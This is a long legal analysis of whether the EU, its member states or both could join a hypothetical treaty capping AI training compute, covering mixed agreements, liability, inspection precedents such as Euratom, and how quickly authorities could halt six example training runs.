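Supporters of exclusive EU competence would first cite the Act's duties on the largest models and recital 1, which bars extra national restrictions. If the Court defined the area as "the risks of the most capable models", it could well find that EU rules cover it to a large extent. The Act need not cover every detail of the area, and a treaty can affect the Act without contradicting it.

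One of the draft's rules could conflict directly with the Act. Scher and colleagues cap further training of existing models at 10^23 FLOP. Suppose a company sells a model that took 10^25 FLOP to train, and the Commission asks it to reduce a systemic risk. If this requires retraining that uses more than 1 per cent of the original computation, the treaty would forbid it, and the company would have to find another remedy or withdraw the model. A member state that accepted the cap would limit how companies can comply with EU law, which is a strong reason to treat the cap as a matter for the Union alone.

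The case for the EU signing alone is weaker for new training runs. Opponents would define the area as "training", where Article 2(8) of the AI Act leaves few EU rules. Supporters could cite the Marrakesh opinion, in which the Court found that the EU had exclusive competence even though EU law left member states a choice. But the copyright directive created that choice and limited how states could use it. The AI Act does not apply to such training, so a state that regulates a run is not using a discretion that the EU gave it.

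Much of the rest of the treaty also lies beyond common EU rules. EU energy law requires data centres of 500 kilowatts or more to report their energy use, but 16 H100s need far less power than that, and the reports do not cover training. The Union has no legislation on research into more efficient training, which the treaty would ban. The EU directive on whistleblowers sets minimum standards that governments may exceed, so under Opinion 2/91 they could probably promise stronger protection themselves. Exports of chips and lithography machines are different, because the Union has exclusive power over trade policy regardless of how much it has legislated.

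Under current law, the Union probably has exclusive competence over those sales and over further training of models already on the EU market. For training a new model that the developer intends to release, the Union's competence is about equally likely to be exclusive or shared, because the Commission applies the Act's risk duties from the start of pre-training. If the developer intends to keep the model internal, competence is probably shared. The Council could decide by qualified majority that the Union would exercise the shared competence alone, unless the treaty was mainly about foreign policy.

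No such vote could give the Union responsibility for national armies. The Union can conclude agreements in foreign and security policy, including on arms control, but these could not override Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union. European governments joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention themselves, and the Union is a party to neither. The Union therefore cannot be the only European Party to the example treaty as drafted. France cannot join it entirely on its own authority either, because some of the obligations belong exclusively to the Union.

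### What a new EU law would change

If the Parliament and the Council put a ceiling of 10^24 FLOP into the AI Act and removed training above it from the exemption in Article 2(8), the Union would have common rules on the treaty's central obligation. Member states could then no longer make their own international commitments on commercial training. To remove any remaining doubt, the legislature could state in the same law that the Union is to conclude agreements on the subject, which is a separate ground for exclusive competence under Article 3(2) TFEU. It could not extend the Union's powers to the armed forces in this way.

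Whether the EU alone could sign would depend on how the legislature drafted the ceiling. If the law let Germany choose a stricter ceiling of 10^23, it would set only a minimum standard, and Germany could argue from Opinion 2/91 that it was still free to accept the stricter limit by treaty. A single ceiling for all 27 states would give much stronger support to the EU's claim to sign alone.

A treaty would help justify the EU law under Article 114, and that law would in turn help establish the Union's exclusive right to conclude the treaty. The institutions could solve this by working on the treaty and the law at the same time. The Commission could propose the law when negotiators agree on the treaty text, the Union could sign soon afterwards, and the Council could wait to conclude the treaty until the law was in force. The proposal alone might count as a foreseeable development of EU rules,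 but it would be a weak basis for exclusivity because lawmakers could still change or reject it. The July 2026 amendments to the AI Act took about eight months from proposal to adoption, so the wait need not be long.

Governments would lose the right to make their own proposals to the treaty's bodies, as well as the right to sign. In 2009 the Court ruled against Greece for sending the International Maritime Organization its own proposal on checking the security of ships and ports, which an EU regulation already covered. Under an EU training law, France could not propose a different ceiling without the Union's agreement. It would first have to persuade its EU partners, and might be outvoted.

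Even with exclusive competence, the Union might be unable to sign the treaty itself, because the draft is open only to states. The International Labour Organization is also open only to states, and in Opinion 2/91 the Court accepted that the Union could exercise its external powers through its member states if an organisation's rules excluded the Union. In 2007 the Council authorised member states to ratify, in the Community's interest, a convention on seafarers' working conditions. France could therefore sign a training treaty in its own name while acting partly on the Union's behalf.

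If negotiators let the Union join, the United States and China might resist giving it 27 votes, but votes would matter less than in the Council of Europe because the example treaty's Executive Council takes its main decisions by consensus. A single European member could block those decisions as effectively as 27 could. It would be harder to negotiate whether Europe got a seat at all, and whether France would let the Commission occupy it.

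### What a security exemption would change

Exempting national security and defence would remove the main obstacle to the EU signing the treaty without its member states. The EU would no longer have to make any commitments about armies, and the treaty would look much more like market regulation than arms control. The Council would then probably vote by qualified majority.

| EU law | Treaty binds governments, including armies | Treaty exempts national security and defence |
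|---|---|---|
| As it stands | The Union cannot join alone; exclusivity covers only some obligations | The Union may join alone if the Council agrees; exclusivity over most new runs is doubtful |
| With a uniform ceiling on training | The Union alone may commit companies, but member states must commit their armies | Probably only the Union may join, unless it empowers its member states |

The table is based on a clause that exempts security completely. If negotiators copied the Council of Europe's wording, governments would still have duties in their security work, and Portugal's objection would apply again. For instance, a clause that required armies to report the size of their training runs would require the member states to sign too, even if it did not limit the runs.

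The exemption should also match the limits of the Union's powers by covering only training that a state's own forces do in its own facilities. The Union could then accept the treaty alone with reasonable confidence, although a small state that depends on contractors might still ask the Court for an opinion.

The same clause would free American and Chinese forces from the ceiling, which Scher and colleagues wanted to avoid. Negotiators could instead put military AI training into a separate protocol, open only to states. The Union would conclude the main treaty, which would cover companies, and each member state would decide whether to bind its armed forces. The protocol would have to take effect at the same time as the main treaty, because otherwise a government could stop its companies from training and continue the same work in its defence ministry.

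## What happens when the EU and its member states both sign

A treaty that binds armies as well as companies, as the example treaty does, needs both the Union and its member states as parties, which makes it a "mixed agreement". The Union has concluded many of these, on subjects from trade to the law of the sea. They usually work well enough because nobody needs to know within a day which of the 28 parties is responsible. Under the example treaty, inspectors would need to know that quickly, because a Party has 24 hours to admit them.

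### When member states have to sign

A treaty has to be mixed, meaning that both the EU and its member states sign it, if any of its obligations lies outside the EU's powers. Advocate General Juliane Kokott compared one such obligation to a drop of pastis that clouds a whole glass of water. The ceiling on military AI training would make the treaty mixed even if no European army ever trained a large model.

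If the Union shares the relevant powers with its member states, whether both sign is a political choice. The 2017 opinion on the trade agreement with Singapore at first seemed to contradict this. IISD's *ECJ rules that European Union–Singapore FTA requires ratification by EU member states* (2017) explains that the Union had exclusive competence for nearly everything in the agreement. The exceptions included portfolio investment, which means buying shares in a company without seeking control of it, and tribunals where foreign investors could sue governments. The Court of Justice of the European Union held that the tribunals required the member states' consent because they take disputes away from national courts.

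For portfolio investment, the reason was different. In the rail convention case (C-600/14), decided later that year, the Court explained that it had only noted that the Council had no majority for letting the Union act alone. Niedźwiedź (2019), in *Case C-600/14 Germany v Council (OTIF)*, sums up the result as "shared is not always mixed".

After the opinion, the Union split the Singapore deal in two. It concluded the trade agreement alone, and that agreement took effect in November 2019. The investment agreement went to the national parliaments. A separate military protocol would divide the training treaty in the same way.

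### Waiting for the parliaments

Each member state ratifies a mixed agreement under its own constitution, and in Belgium the regional parliaments have a say too. The trade agreement with Canada (CETA) shows how long ratification can take. In 2016 the Commission believed the Union could conclude CETA alone, but it proposed a mixed agreement because governments insisted. That October the parliament of Wallonia, a region of 3.6 million people, refused to let Belgium sign and delayed the ceremony by several days. The Cypriot parliament voted against CETA in 2020, and the French Senate did so in 2024. At the end of 2024, more than eight years after the signing, ten member states had not ratified it.

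If the computation needed for a given ability kept falling by a factor of three each year, a limit on computation would be ineffective eight years after governments signed. By then, a permitted run of 10^24 FLOP could produce a model that would have taken about 6.6 × 10^27 FLOP at signing.

CETA has nevertheless governed most trade between Canada and the Union since September 2017. Article 218(5) TFEU lets the Council apply a treaty provisionally before ratification, and the Council did so for the parts of CETA within the Union's powers. The Cypriot and French votes did not end provisional application because neither government formally notified the Council that ratification had permanently failed.

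The Council could provisionally apply the training treaty's ceiling on companies from the day of signature. The Union would then have an obligation to the United States and China, but Mistral would have to comply only once EU or French law required it to. The treaty would not bind a member state's army until that state's parliament had voted, except where the constitution lets the government apply a treaty provisionally. Other Parties might also distrust a provisional commitment. In 2016, Germany's Constitutional Court allowed the government to approve the signing of CETA partly on the understanding that Germany could end provisional application on its own.

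### Joining while some states stay out

The Union does not have to wait for every national parliament to approve a treaty before joining it. The Court settled this in Opinion 1/19, about the Istanbul Convention, a Council of Europe treaty on violence against women. The Union signed it in 2017, but several governments opposed it, and in 2018 Bulgaria's Constitutional Court declared it incompatible with the Bulgarian constitution. The Council followed its usual practice with mixed agreements and waited for a "common accord", meaning that every member state agrees to join for its own part. According to the Commission, this practice had blocked agreements on many subjects even though a qualified majority clearly supported them.

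In 2021 the Court of Justice of the European Union held that the Council may not make its decision depend on all 27 member states agreeing first. The EU Treaties prescribe a qualified majority, and that requirement would give each state a veto over the Union's own decision. The Council may continue discussions without a deadline to seek wider support, but a majority can demand a vote at any time. The Union joined the convention in June 2023, when six member states had not yet joined.

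Bulgaria and others had objected that the Union would be taking on obligations it could not meet if some states stayed out. The Court replied that in a mixed agreement the Union commits itself only within its own powers, even if a member state refuses to join. The Union might still incur liability towards other parties, but this would not make its decision to join invalid under EU law.

If France refused to join the training treaty but the Union joined, the treaty would still bind France for commercial training through EU law, but the French army could train whatever it wanted. This would be a much bigger gap than Bulgaria's absence from the Istanbul Convention. France has nuclear weapons, a large defence budget and Europe's best-known AI company, so the United States and China would have good reason to refuse to sign unless France did.

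The Union can also join a treaty for only some of its powers. The Council limited the Union's accession to the Istanbul Convention to matters of exclusive competence because it had no majority for anything wider. The Court of Justice of the European Union declined to say whether this partial accession complies with the convention, because that is a question of international law. Under present EU law, joining the example treaty on the same basis would leave most of its limits on new training runs to the member states.

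Ireland and Denmark have opt-outs from EU criminal and asylum law, which complicate the matter further. The Council signed the Istanbul Convention by two separate decisions so that Ireland could take part in only one. The example treaty's promise of asylum for whistleblowers would raise the same difficulty, since a promise by the Union would not cover a whistleblower who fled to Denmark.

### Declarations of competence

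Other parties to a mixed agreement need to know who is responsible for each obligation. The Union usually tells them in a declaration of competence which obligations fall to it and which fall to its member states. This declaration is unusually important under the United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea, because Annex IX makes an international organisation a party only to the extent of the powers it has declared. The member states are presumed to be responsible for any matter the declaration does not mention.

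The European Community joined the convention in 1998 with a declaration that the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea quotes (ITLOS 2015). The Community claimed exclusive competence for conserving and managing sea fish. Member states would enforce its rules, register ships and impose penalties, and would share competence with it over research and over development aid. If a Spanish trawler fishes illegally in another country's waters, that country can tell from the declaration that the Community makes the rules and Spain punishes the captain, but not who is liable if both do their jobs badly.

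In the declaration, the Community also said that its powers were subject to "continuous development" and promised to amend the text if necessary. Seventeen years later, after a major revision of the EU Treaties, the tribunal was still working from the 1998 text. The EU has little incentive to amend a declaration, because each amendment reopens the dispute between the Commission and the member states over who may do what.

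For the training treaty, the Union might declare that it is responsible for commercial training and its member states for national security. This would leave it unclear who is responsible when a company trains a model for the French defence ministry. The Union and France could each plausibly say the other was responsible, or both could claim responsibility and disagree on whether to admit inspectors. The declaration would also be out of date whenever the Parliament and the Council amended the AI Act.

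The EU's Court of Justice does not treat declarations as decisive. In Opinion 1/19 it described a possible declaration under the Istanbul Convention as a way to specify the Union's powers "on an indicative basis". An American negotiator could fairly ask how far to rely on such a declaration if the Union's judges may later divide the powers differently. The Union avoided this problem when it joined the Council of Europe's AI convention, because it claims all the duties itself. The declarations that the Council of the European Union approved in April 2026 explain how the Union will apply the convention to companies and in which territories, but do not divide duties.

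### Who answers for a breach

The best guide to liability is an advisory opinion from April 2015. A fisheries commission of seven West African states had asked the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea who is liable when foreign vessels fish illegally in their waters, including vessels licensed under an agreement with an international organisation. At the time, the Union was the only organisation with the power to make such agreements that had joined the law-of-the-sea convention.

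A government has a duty of due diligence over trawlers that fly its flag, according to ITLOS's *Tribunal Delivers Its Advisory Opinion Regarding Illegal, Unreported and Unregulated Fishing Activities* (2015). It must take all necessary and appropriate measures to prevent them from fishing illegally, and it breaches the convention and is liable only if it fails to take those measures. If the Union alone concluded the fishing agreement, in a field of exclusive competence, this duty passes to the Union, and only the Union can be liable.

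The example treaty obliges Parties not to permit prohibited training, and a tribunal would probably read this as a duty of due diligence too. If Mistral secretly exceeded the ceiling, the Union would not be liable merely because the run had happened. But the standard would be demanding. ITLOS cites an earlier opinion that riskier activities call for more diligence, and that new scientific knowledge can raise the standard. ITLOS also requires penalties that deter offenders and deprive them of their gains. The AI Act's fines would probably not deter the Frankfurt company, so the Union could hardly meet that requirement with them. A single badly supervised run would be enough to make the Union liable, because the frequency of violations is irrelevant.

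The law-of-the-sea convention, which both the Union and its member states have joined, lets another party ask them which is responsible for a particular matter. If they do not answer within a reasonable time, or contradict each other, they become jointly and severally liable, so the injured country can claim full reparation from either. The Court of Justice similarly held in 1994 that the Community and its member states were jointly liable for every obligation in the Lomé Convention on development aid, unless the convention expressly provided otherwise.

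A "reasonable time" might be too long to wait during a training run. The Union's lawyers might take two weeks to write a letter about competence, and a developer with 1,000 H100 chips could pass the ceiling in that time. Reparation would also be a poor remedy, because the dangerous model would still exist after the money was paid.

The Commission can sue a member state that neglects its part of a mixed agreement. It sued France over the Étang de Berre, a saltwater lagoon near Marseille into which a hydroelectric plant was discharging fresh water and silt. In *Commission of the European Communities v French Republic* (2004), the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that France had broken the Mediterranean pollution convention and its protocol. No Community rule dealt specifically with such discharges, but Community law covered much of the wider field, and the Community had accepted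 responsibility towards the other parties. The Commission could therefore probably sue Germany under a mixed training treaty for tolerating an illegal commercial run. A judgment would take far longer than the run, although the Court can order interim measures.

### What loyalty forbids member states to do

Member states that sign alongside the Union are still bound by Article 4(3) of the Treaty on European Union, which requires them and the Union to cooperate sincerely with each other. Two disputes show how far this duty can limit a government.

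Ireland objected to a British plant at Sellafield, on the Irish Sea, that made mixed-oxide nuclear fuel. In 2001 it started arbitration under the law-of-the-sea convention against the United Kingdom, then also a member state. The Commission sued Ireland in the Court of Justice of the European Union and won. According to the summary of *Commission of the European Communities v Ireland* (2006), the Community had exercised its powers over marine pollution when it joined the convention, so the provisions at issue had become part of Community law. Only the Court of Justice may settle disputes between member states about that law. Ireland should also have informed and consulted the Commission before going to arbitration.

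If France suspected that Germany was hiding a commercial training run above the ceiling, it would therefore have to complain to the EU Court of Justice, not to a tribunal under the training treaty. The United States could still use the treaty's own procedure against Germany. France would not have to take a complaint about AI training by the German army to the Court, because EU law would not cover that training. It would still be wise to consult the Commission first if the same cluster also served companies.

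The other dispute concerned PFOS, a persistent chemical used in firefighting foam and stain repellents. In 2005 Sweden proposed adding it to the Stockholm Convention on persistent pollutants, a mixed agreement. Ministers and officials had discussed which substances to propose but had not yet agreed to include PFOS, according to *Case C-246/07 Commission v. Sweden (PFOS)*. Although the Union and its member states shared competence over the subject, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled against Sweden in *European Commission v Kingdom of Sweden* (2010). According to van Zeben (2017), Sweden lost because it had broken with a common strategy in the Council, which weakened the negotiating position of the Union and its member states. By the time of the judgment, the convention's parties had already agreed to restrict the chemical.

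Delgado Casteleiro and Larik criticise this line of cases in *The Duty to Remain Silent*, arguing that the Court has turned a duty to try to cooperate into a strict duty not to act, which falls mainly on the member states. The duty also applies to voting. In 2014 the Council decided how the Union and its states would vote at a meeting of the international rail organisation. Germany voted against the Council's position on two amendments and openly contested the Union's right to vote on one of them. The Court ruled against Germany in March 2019 in *Commission v Germany*.

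This discipline helps the Union negotiate, but it could slow the response to a fast-moving danger. If Dutch researchers found that models trained with 5 × 10^23 FLOP can already do something catastrophic, the Netherlands might break EU law by proposing a lower ceiling while the Council was still debating its position. The Council could reduce this risk by agreeing in advance that any government may send technical evidence to the treaty's bodies at once, and may make its own proposal if ministers have not decided within, say, ten days.

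### Euratom's inspectors and the military exclusion

Nuclear energy is the closest precedent for double inspection. Euratom, the European Atomic Energy Community, is legally separate from the Union but has the same members and institutions. Its 1957 treaty requires the Commission to make sure nobody diverts nuclear material from its declared use. Under Article 81, Commission inspectors have access at all times to the places, data and people they need. If an operator refuses, the Commission can ask the President of the Court of Justice for an order, and the President must decide within three days. In urgent cases the Commission can issue the order itself and seek approval afterwards.

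Article 83 lets the Commission withdraw a company's nuclear material or put the company under outside administration for up to four months, twice the length of the Frankfurt run. The AI Office has no comparable powers over companies that train models.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty added a second inspectorate by requiring states without nuclear weapons to accept checks by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), though it lets them arrange these checks together. Euratom is not a party to the treaty, but in 1973 it and its members without nuclear weapons signed an agreement with the IAEA. Under this agreement, Euratom keeps accounts of the nuclear material and inspects plants, while the IAEA verifies the results and takes its own measurements. The two have shared equipment and coordinated their inspections more closely since 1992.

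The training treaty could copy this arrangement. The Commission would register chip clusters and inspect companies, and the treaty's inspectors would check the Commission's findings on site. The United States and China would probably not accept European inspectors alone, just as other countries did not want Euratom to be the only inspector of its own members.

Article 84 of the Euratom Treaty exempts material intended for defence from the Commission's checks, but only while it is being specially processed for that purpose or after it has gone into a military establishment. Until then, French uranium is subject to the checks even if it may later be used in a warhead. In 2005 the Court went further and held in Case C-61/03 that the Treaty does not apply to military uses of nuclear energy at all. In that case, the Commission had asked Britain for data on the radioactive waste from dismantling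 Jason, a small reactor that the Royal Navy had used for training in Greenwich.

The boundary in Article 84 works because special processing is a physical step that inspectors can see. A chip looks the same whether it is training a translation program or a military planning program, and its owner can switch between them in minutes. For chips, the boundary would have to depend on the building and who controls it. A cluster would stay under the Commission's supervision until the state took it over and moved it to a declared military site.

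Under Euratom's model, European inspectors then no longer monitor the army's material, and because France is a nuclear-weapon state, the IAEA doesn't monitor most of it either. The example treaty would not allow that, so France would have to admit the treaty's inspectors to the military site itself, without the Commission.

### The Arms Trade Treaty

The United Nations General Assembly adopted the Arms Trade Treaty on 2 April 2013. Governments that join must assess exports of conventional weapons and refuse those that would, for example, help to commit atrocities. Only states can become parties, as with the example treaty, so the Union could not ratify it. According to EU Monitor's *Considerations on COM(2013)482*, some of the treaty's provisions fell under the Union's exclusive competence, either because they were trade policy or because they affected the EU's internal rules on moving arms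 and explosives. Member states therefore could not ratify the treaty on their own authority.

The institutions solved this by authorising the member states to act for the Union:

- On 11 March 2013 the Council authorised the Commission to negotiate on matters of exclusive competence, as the European Parliament's *Arms Trade Treaty* (2014) notes.
- On 27 May the Council let member states sign "in the interests of the European Union", by a foreign-policy decision.
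- On 5 February 2014 the European Parliament consented to ratification.
- On 3 March the Council authorised ratification. The Council of the European Union's *Council Decision of 3 March 2014* (2014) rests on Articles 114 and 207 TFEU.

Seventeen member states ratified together on 2 April 2014, and the treaty took effect that December.

This is the easiest way to use the example treaty without changing its wording. France would ratify once, acting for the Union on matters that only the Union may decide and for itself on matters concerning its army. The United States and China would deal with ordinary states and could hold France to the whole text, so they would not need a declaration of competence.

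France would be taking a risk, however, because it would answer to other Parties for rules that it may no longer be free to make. International law does not normally excuse a country for breaking a treaty because of its domestic law, and other Parties would probably reject EU law as an excuse too. France should therefore insist that the Union adopt the ceiling on companies first. The authorisation also allows France to ratify but does not require it to. If France then declined to join, the treaty would not apply to French companies even indirectly, because the Union would not be a Party. Any EU law on training would still apply to them.

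The Arms Trade Treaty was also an easier case because it has no inspectors, sets no numerical limits and leaves each government to judge its own exports. It therefore hardly mattered which European authority was responsible at any given time.

### Clauses for the training treaty

If negotiators want the Union at the table, they need to rewrite the example treaty in at least five places:

1. **Admission.** A regional organisation may join if its member states have given it powers over matters in the treaty. It may join before they do.
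2. **Voting.** The organisation votes with as many votes as it has member states that are Parties, or those states vote themselves, but never both on the same question. The organisation announces before each meeting who will vote.
3. **Declaration of competence.** The organisation and its members state article by article who is responsible. Other Parties may rely on the latest version until they receive a new one, and anything it omits falls to the member states.
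4. **Liability.** The organisation and the member state where the chips are located are jointly liable for commercial runs. The state alone answers for its armed forces.
5. **Entry into force.** The organisation's ratification does not count in addition to those of its members. The ceiling on companies applies provisionally from signature.

The admission clause lets the Union join before its member states. The law-of-the-sea convention instead made the European Community wait until a majority of them had joined, which suits a treaty that isn't urgent. The Union should join a treaty on AI training first because its rules for companies don't have to wait for national parliaments.

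The voting clause follows the Stockholm Convention and prevents double counting. Negotiators should apply the same rule to inspections. Otherwise the Union's accession would add 20 challenge inspections a year to those its members already face, even though the Union has no territory of its own.

The declaration should bind the Union and its member states towards other Parties even if the Court of Justice later divides their powers differently. The Court might object if an international tribunal could make a final decision on that division. In 2014 it blocked the Union's accession to the European Convention on Human Rights, partly because the European Court of Human Rights could have made such decisions. A declaration written by the Union and its member states leaves the decision with them, and joint liability means that the tribunal seldom needs to consider the division. The treaty should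 also require whichever authority inspectors reach first to give them access within 24 hours, so that they don't have to wait for the Union and its member states to settle which of them is competent.

Joint liability should not cover the armed forces' own facilities, because the Union has no power to control what happens there and would refuse to accept responsibility for it. The Union and the member state should both be liable when a company trains a model for a defence ministry, since that is where they are most likely to disagree about who is in charge. They could agree between themselves how to divide the cost. A member state outside the treaty could not share this liability, so the Union alone would be liable for companies there and would have a strong reason to persuade that state to join.

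The entry-into-force clause is the hardest to get right. The United States and China could require France and a few other military powers to ratify before the treaty binds anyone, but that could keep it from ever taking effect. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which needs ratification by 44 named states, has not taken effect since it opened for signature in 1996. A safer design would let the rules for companies take full effect once the Union, the United States and China had ratified, and give France and the other military powers a fixed period, perhaps a year, to ratify the rules for armies. If one of them missed the deadline, the other Parties could suspend their own military limits, but the ceiling on companies would stay in force.

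## Who could stop six different training runs

The six examples below apply a hypothetical law. In each case, the example treaty is in force as a mixed agreement, with the clauses on admission and joint liability suggested above, and every member state except Poland has ratified it. The Parliament and the Council have also used Article 114 to prohibit training above 10^24 FLOP in the Union. The regulation lets the Commission order a developer to stop, and it requires each member state to name an authority that can enter a data centre and cut the power.

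The hypothetical regulation also copies the security exclusion in Article 2(3) of the EU AI Act, but rewords it because the original mentions only AI systems on the market or in use. The new wording excludes training runs "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whoever carries them out.

### How quickly European authorities could act

Authorities have to find a training run before they can stop it. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) estimates that satellites reliably detect data centres above 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100 chips, and may miss smaller ones. The 20,000-chip cluster near Frankfurt is large enough to detect, but a 1,000-chip cluster, which reaches the ceiling in 12 days, is too small to detect reliably. Sales records are of limited help. The research organisation Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier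 AI chips to the companies that own them, but its survey of large data centres located only 15 per cent of the total. To find smaller clusters, authorities would depend on the treaty's registers and on information from data-centre owners and employees.

Once inspectors are in a declared facility, stopping the run is physically easy, though the legal steps take longer. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that the operator can cut the power to all the chips from a single point.

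An order from the Commission would bind the developer immediately. The developer could challenge it in the EU's General Court, but under Article 278 TFEU it would have to obey in the meantime unless the court suspended the order. The Commission has a similar emergency power in competition law. When it used that power against the chip maker Broadcom in 2019, it sent its objections in June but did not order interim measures until October, 16 weeks later, because the company had a right to be heard first. A training law would have to let the Commission order the halt first and hear the developer within days. The Commission also has no police, so if the developer ignored the order and the daily fines, national officers would have to force entry.

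National authorities can act within hours. In Germany, prosecutors may order a search without a judge if waiting for one would endanger the evidence. A civil court could also issue an urgent injunction at a competitor's request, since the Court of Justice held in *Muñoz* (2002) that traders may sue each other to enforce an EU regulation. Criminal trials punish people long after the run is over. Cross-border police cooperation can also be slow. Under a European Investigation Order, authorities in another member state have 30 days to accept a request for evidence and another 90 to carry it out, though they should decide within 24 hours, if they can, on urgent steps to preserve evidence.

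If Germany refused to enforce the ban, the Commission could bring an infringement action under Article 258 TFEU. It must first send a formal letter and then a reasoned opinion, and governments usually have two months to answer each. A judgment often takes about two more years. Article 259 lets another member state sue instead, after giving the Commission three months to respond. Under Article 260 the losing government must comply, but the Court normally fines it only after a second case.

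Article 279 allows the Court to order interim measures once the main case is before it. The applicant has to show a plausible case and a risk of serious and irreparable harm, and the Court weighs the interests on both sides. In 2003 the Commission gave Austria one week to answer each of its letters about a ban on certain lorries on a Tyrolean motorway. It then sued and, five weeks after the first letter, obtained an order suspending the ban. In five weeks the Frankfurt cluster would perform 6 × 10^25 FLOP, sixty times the ceiling.

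Governments can also disobey the Court. In May 2021, at the Czech Republic's request, the Court ordered Poland to stop mining lignite at Turów, near the Czech border. Poland kept mining, even after the Court imposed a daily penalty of €500,000 that September. The two governments settled the dispute in February 2022.

These actions are of little use against an army that breaks a commitment to the ceiling made under EU foreign policy, because the Court has almost no jurisdiction over that policy. The other treaty Parties could still complain.

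### Whether inspectors could order a halt themselves

The treaty's staff might be faster than any European authority. Scher and colleagues would let the technical body order a pause if monitoring of an approved run reveals worrying capabilities, and they envisage switches that would let the Executive Council disable chips remotely. The draft does not specify whether a pause order binds the developer or only its government, and EU law treats the two cases very differently.

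The nearest guidance is Opinion 1/17, which approved CETA's tribunals for foreign investors. The Court of Justice of the European Union's press release on the opinion, *The mechanism for the resolution of disputes between investors and States* (2019), explains that the Union may accept binding decisions from an outside court, provided that court does not interpret EU law beyond the agreement or prevent the EU institutions from working as the Union's constitutional framework requires. CETA respects these limits partly because the Union decides whether an investor must sue it or a member state, so the tribunals never rule on the division of powers between them. The tribunals also cannot question the level of protection the Union has chosen for public safety.

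Inspectors do not interpret EU law when they count a training run's operations, but they would if they ruled that the run was not "exclusively" military under the hypothetical regulation, or that the Union rather than France was responsible for it. The example treaty has no military exemption, so inspectors do not need to make the first ruling and can report that a run has passed 10^24 FLOP without asking what the model is for.

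An order binding a company directly would cause more trouble. The Charter entitles the company to an effective remedy before a court, but EU judges cannot annul a decision of the treaty's technical body. In *Kadi* (2008), the Court reviewed an EU regulation that froze a man's assets because the United Nations Security Council had listed him, and annulled it as far as it concerned him. The Court would probably insist on reviewing a halt too, which it can do only if a European authority has adopted the decision.

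One clause in the draft could still put the two systems in conflict. A Party that discovers a prohibited run must halt it, and the run may resume only if the technical body approves. Suppose the Commission halts a run and the General Court later finds that inspectors counted wrongly and the run would have ended at 8 × 10^23 FLOP. The Commission would have to lift its order, but the treaty would forbid the run to resume until the technical body approved. Negotiators could avoid this by requiring the technical body to reconsider at once and give reasons after a court finds such an error.

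Approval of smaller runs raises the same problem. Under the draft, a German university that wants to train with 5 × 10^23 FLOP needs written approval from an American and a Chinese inspector, either of whom may refuse. If EU law made their signatures a condition of training, either inspector could prevent lawful research, and no European court could examine why. Any refusal should come from a European authority that has received the inspectors' reasons.

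International inspectors therefore probably cannot halt a company's run on their own authority, but the regulation could require the Commission or the national authority to adopt a provisional order within two hours of their report and hear the developer afterwards. Whichever of them issues the order could also operate the remote switch. The Court has not ruled on a technical body of this kind, so the negotiators should include these clauses in any request for its opinion.

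### The six runs

A French company uses the 20,000 chips near Frankfurt to train a model for sale and passes the ceiling after 14 hours. Inspectors in the declared facility notice, Germany cuts the power, and the Commission orders the company not to continue elsewhere. The Commission can fine the company, and a German court can also imprison its managers if the Union has adopted a directive on penalties. The Commission and the court would have to coordinate, because EU law forbids a second criminal punishment for the same conduct. Recital 15 of the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) states this about the AI Act's newest prohibitions. The Union and Germany are jointly responsible to the other Parties. The law contains no gap here, so success depends on whether governments pay for enough inspectors.

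If the company instead keeps the model for internal research, the ban still applies, because it prohibits the training and not the sale. But no customer or product launch would reveal the run, so detecting it would depend more on registers and whistleblowers. A commercial developer that challenged the use of Article 114 would probably lose, but a university might win. The ban would still apply while the case was pending, since national courts cannot declare an EU regulation invalid and may suspend its effects only under strict conditions.

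The contractor's case is much worse for the Union. A French company trains a model of 10^25 FLOP for the defence ministry on 1,000 of its own chips. The copied exclusion applies whatever type of entity does the work, so the Commission cannot issue orders or fines. If the contractor secretly planned to sell the model to civilian customers as well, the ban would apply, but the Commission would have to prove the plan while France withheld the contract on security grounds. Treaty inspectors may see the run and report it, but only France, which ordered it, can halt it. The Union would still be liable alongside France under the joint-liability clause, even though Union law gives it no power to stop the run.

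A government could also widen the national-security exclusion by relabelling projects. Vogiatzoglou warns that the AI Act leaves the line between national security and public security unclear. An interior ministry could call a policing model a national-security model, and the Commission might need a court judgment to show otherwise.

A run on a publicly funded supercomputer is the easiest to stop. Suppose a project on a EuroHPC machine with 20,000 chips is training one model for both hospitals and army medics. Its purpose is not exclusively military, and nobody can divide the run into civilian and military parts, so the whole run is illegal if it exceeds the ceiling. The operator can see the job in its queue and cancel it in minutes.

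Punishing EuroHPC would be more awkward. It is a Union body that owns several of its machines, and the Commission sits on its governing board, so the Commission would be investigating a project it had helped to oversee. Under the protocol on the Union's privileges and immunities, national authorities may not seize Union property without the permission of the Court of Justice. German police could seize a private company's chips the same day, but they would need the Court's permission to seize EuroHPC's. The Court enforced such immunity in 2020, when it ruled against Slovenia because police had seized documents belonging to the European Central Bank's archives during a search of the national central bank.

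The project could also drop its hospitals and present itself as pure defence research. The Union already funds such research through the European Defence Fund. Besliu (2026), in *Europe’s AI Act Leaves a Gap for Military AI Entering Civilian Life*, describes two AI projects that the Fund supports, with €18 million and €13.5 million, and reports that no EU institution has authority to track the resulting systems once a project ends. The copied exclusion would exempt a defence project's training run even if the Union paid for it, but the Union could still make compliance with the ceiling a condition of the grant.

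In Poland, which has not ratified the treaty, a company starts a run on 1,000 chips. The EU ban applies there as it does in Germany, so the Commission can order the company to stop and the Polish authority has to cut the power. If the government refuses, even the five-week route to an interim order is too slow, because the company needs only 12 days to reach the ceiling. Poland has not itself promised to admit the treaty's inspectors, so the regulation should let Commission officials bring them along. Only the Union is responsible to the other Parties for the run.

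The draft also sets harsh terms for states outside the treaty, but it does not address a state that is outside the treaty and inside the EU. Parties must presume against selling AI chips to any state outside the treaty. If Germany joined and Poland did not, Germany would have to hold back chips that EU free-movement law lets a Polish company buy. As a last resort, Parties may use military force to destroy AI hardware, and the other Parties promise not to treat this as aggression. But Article 42(7) of the Treaty on European Union obliges Germany to help Poland if Poland is the victim of armed aggression, so a strike on a Polish data centre would force Germany to choose between the two commitments. The treaty therefore needs a clause that treats companies in every EU member state as inside the treaty once the Union has joined.

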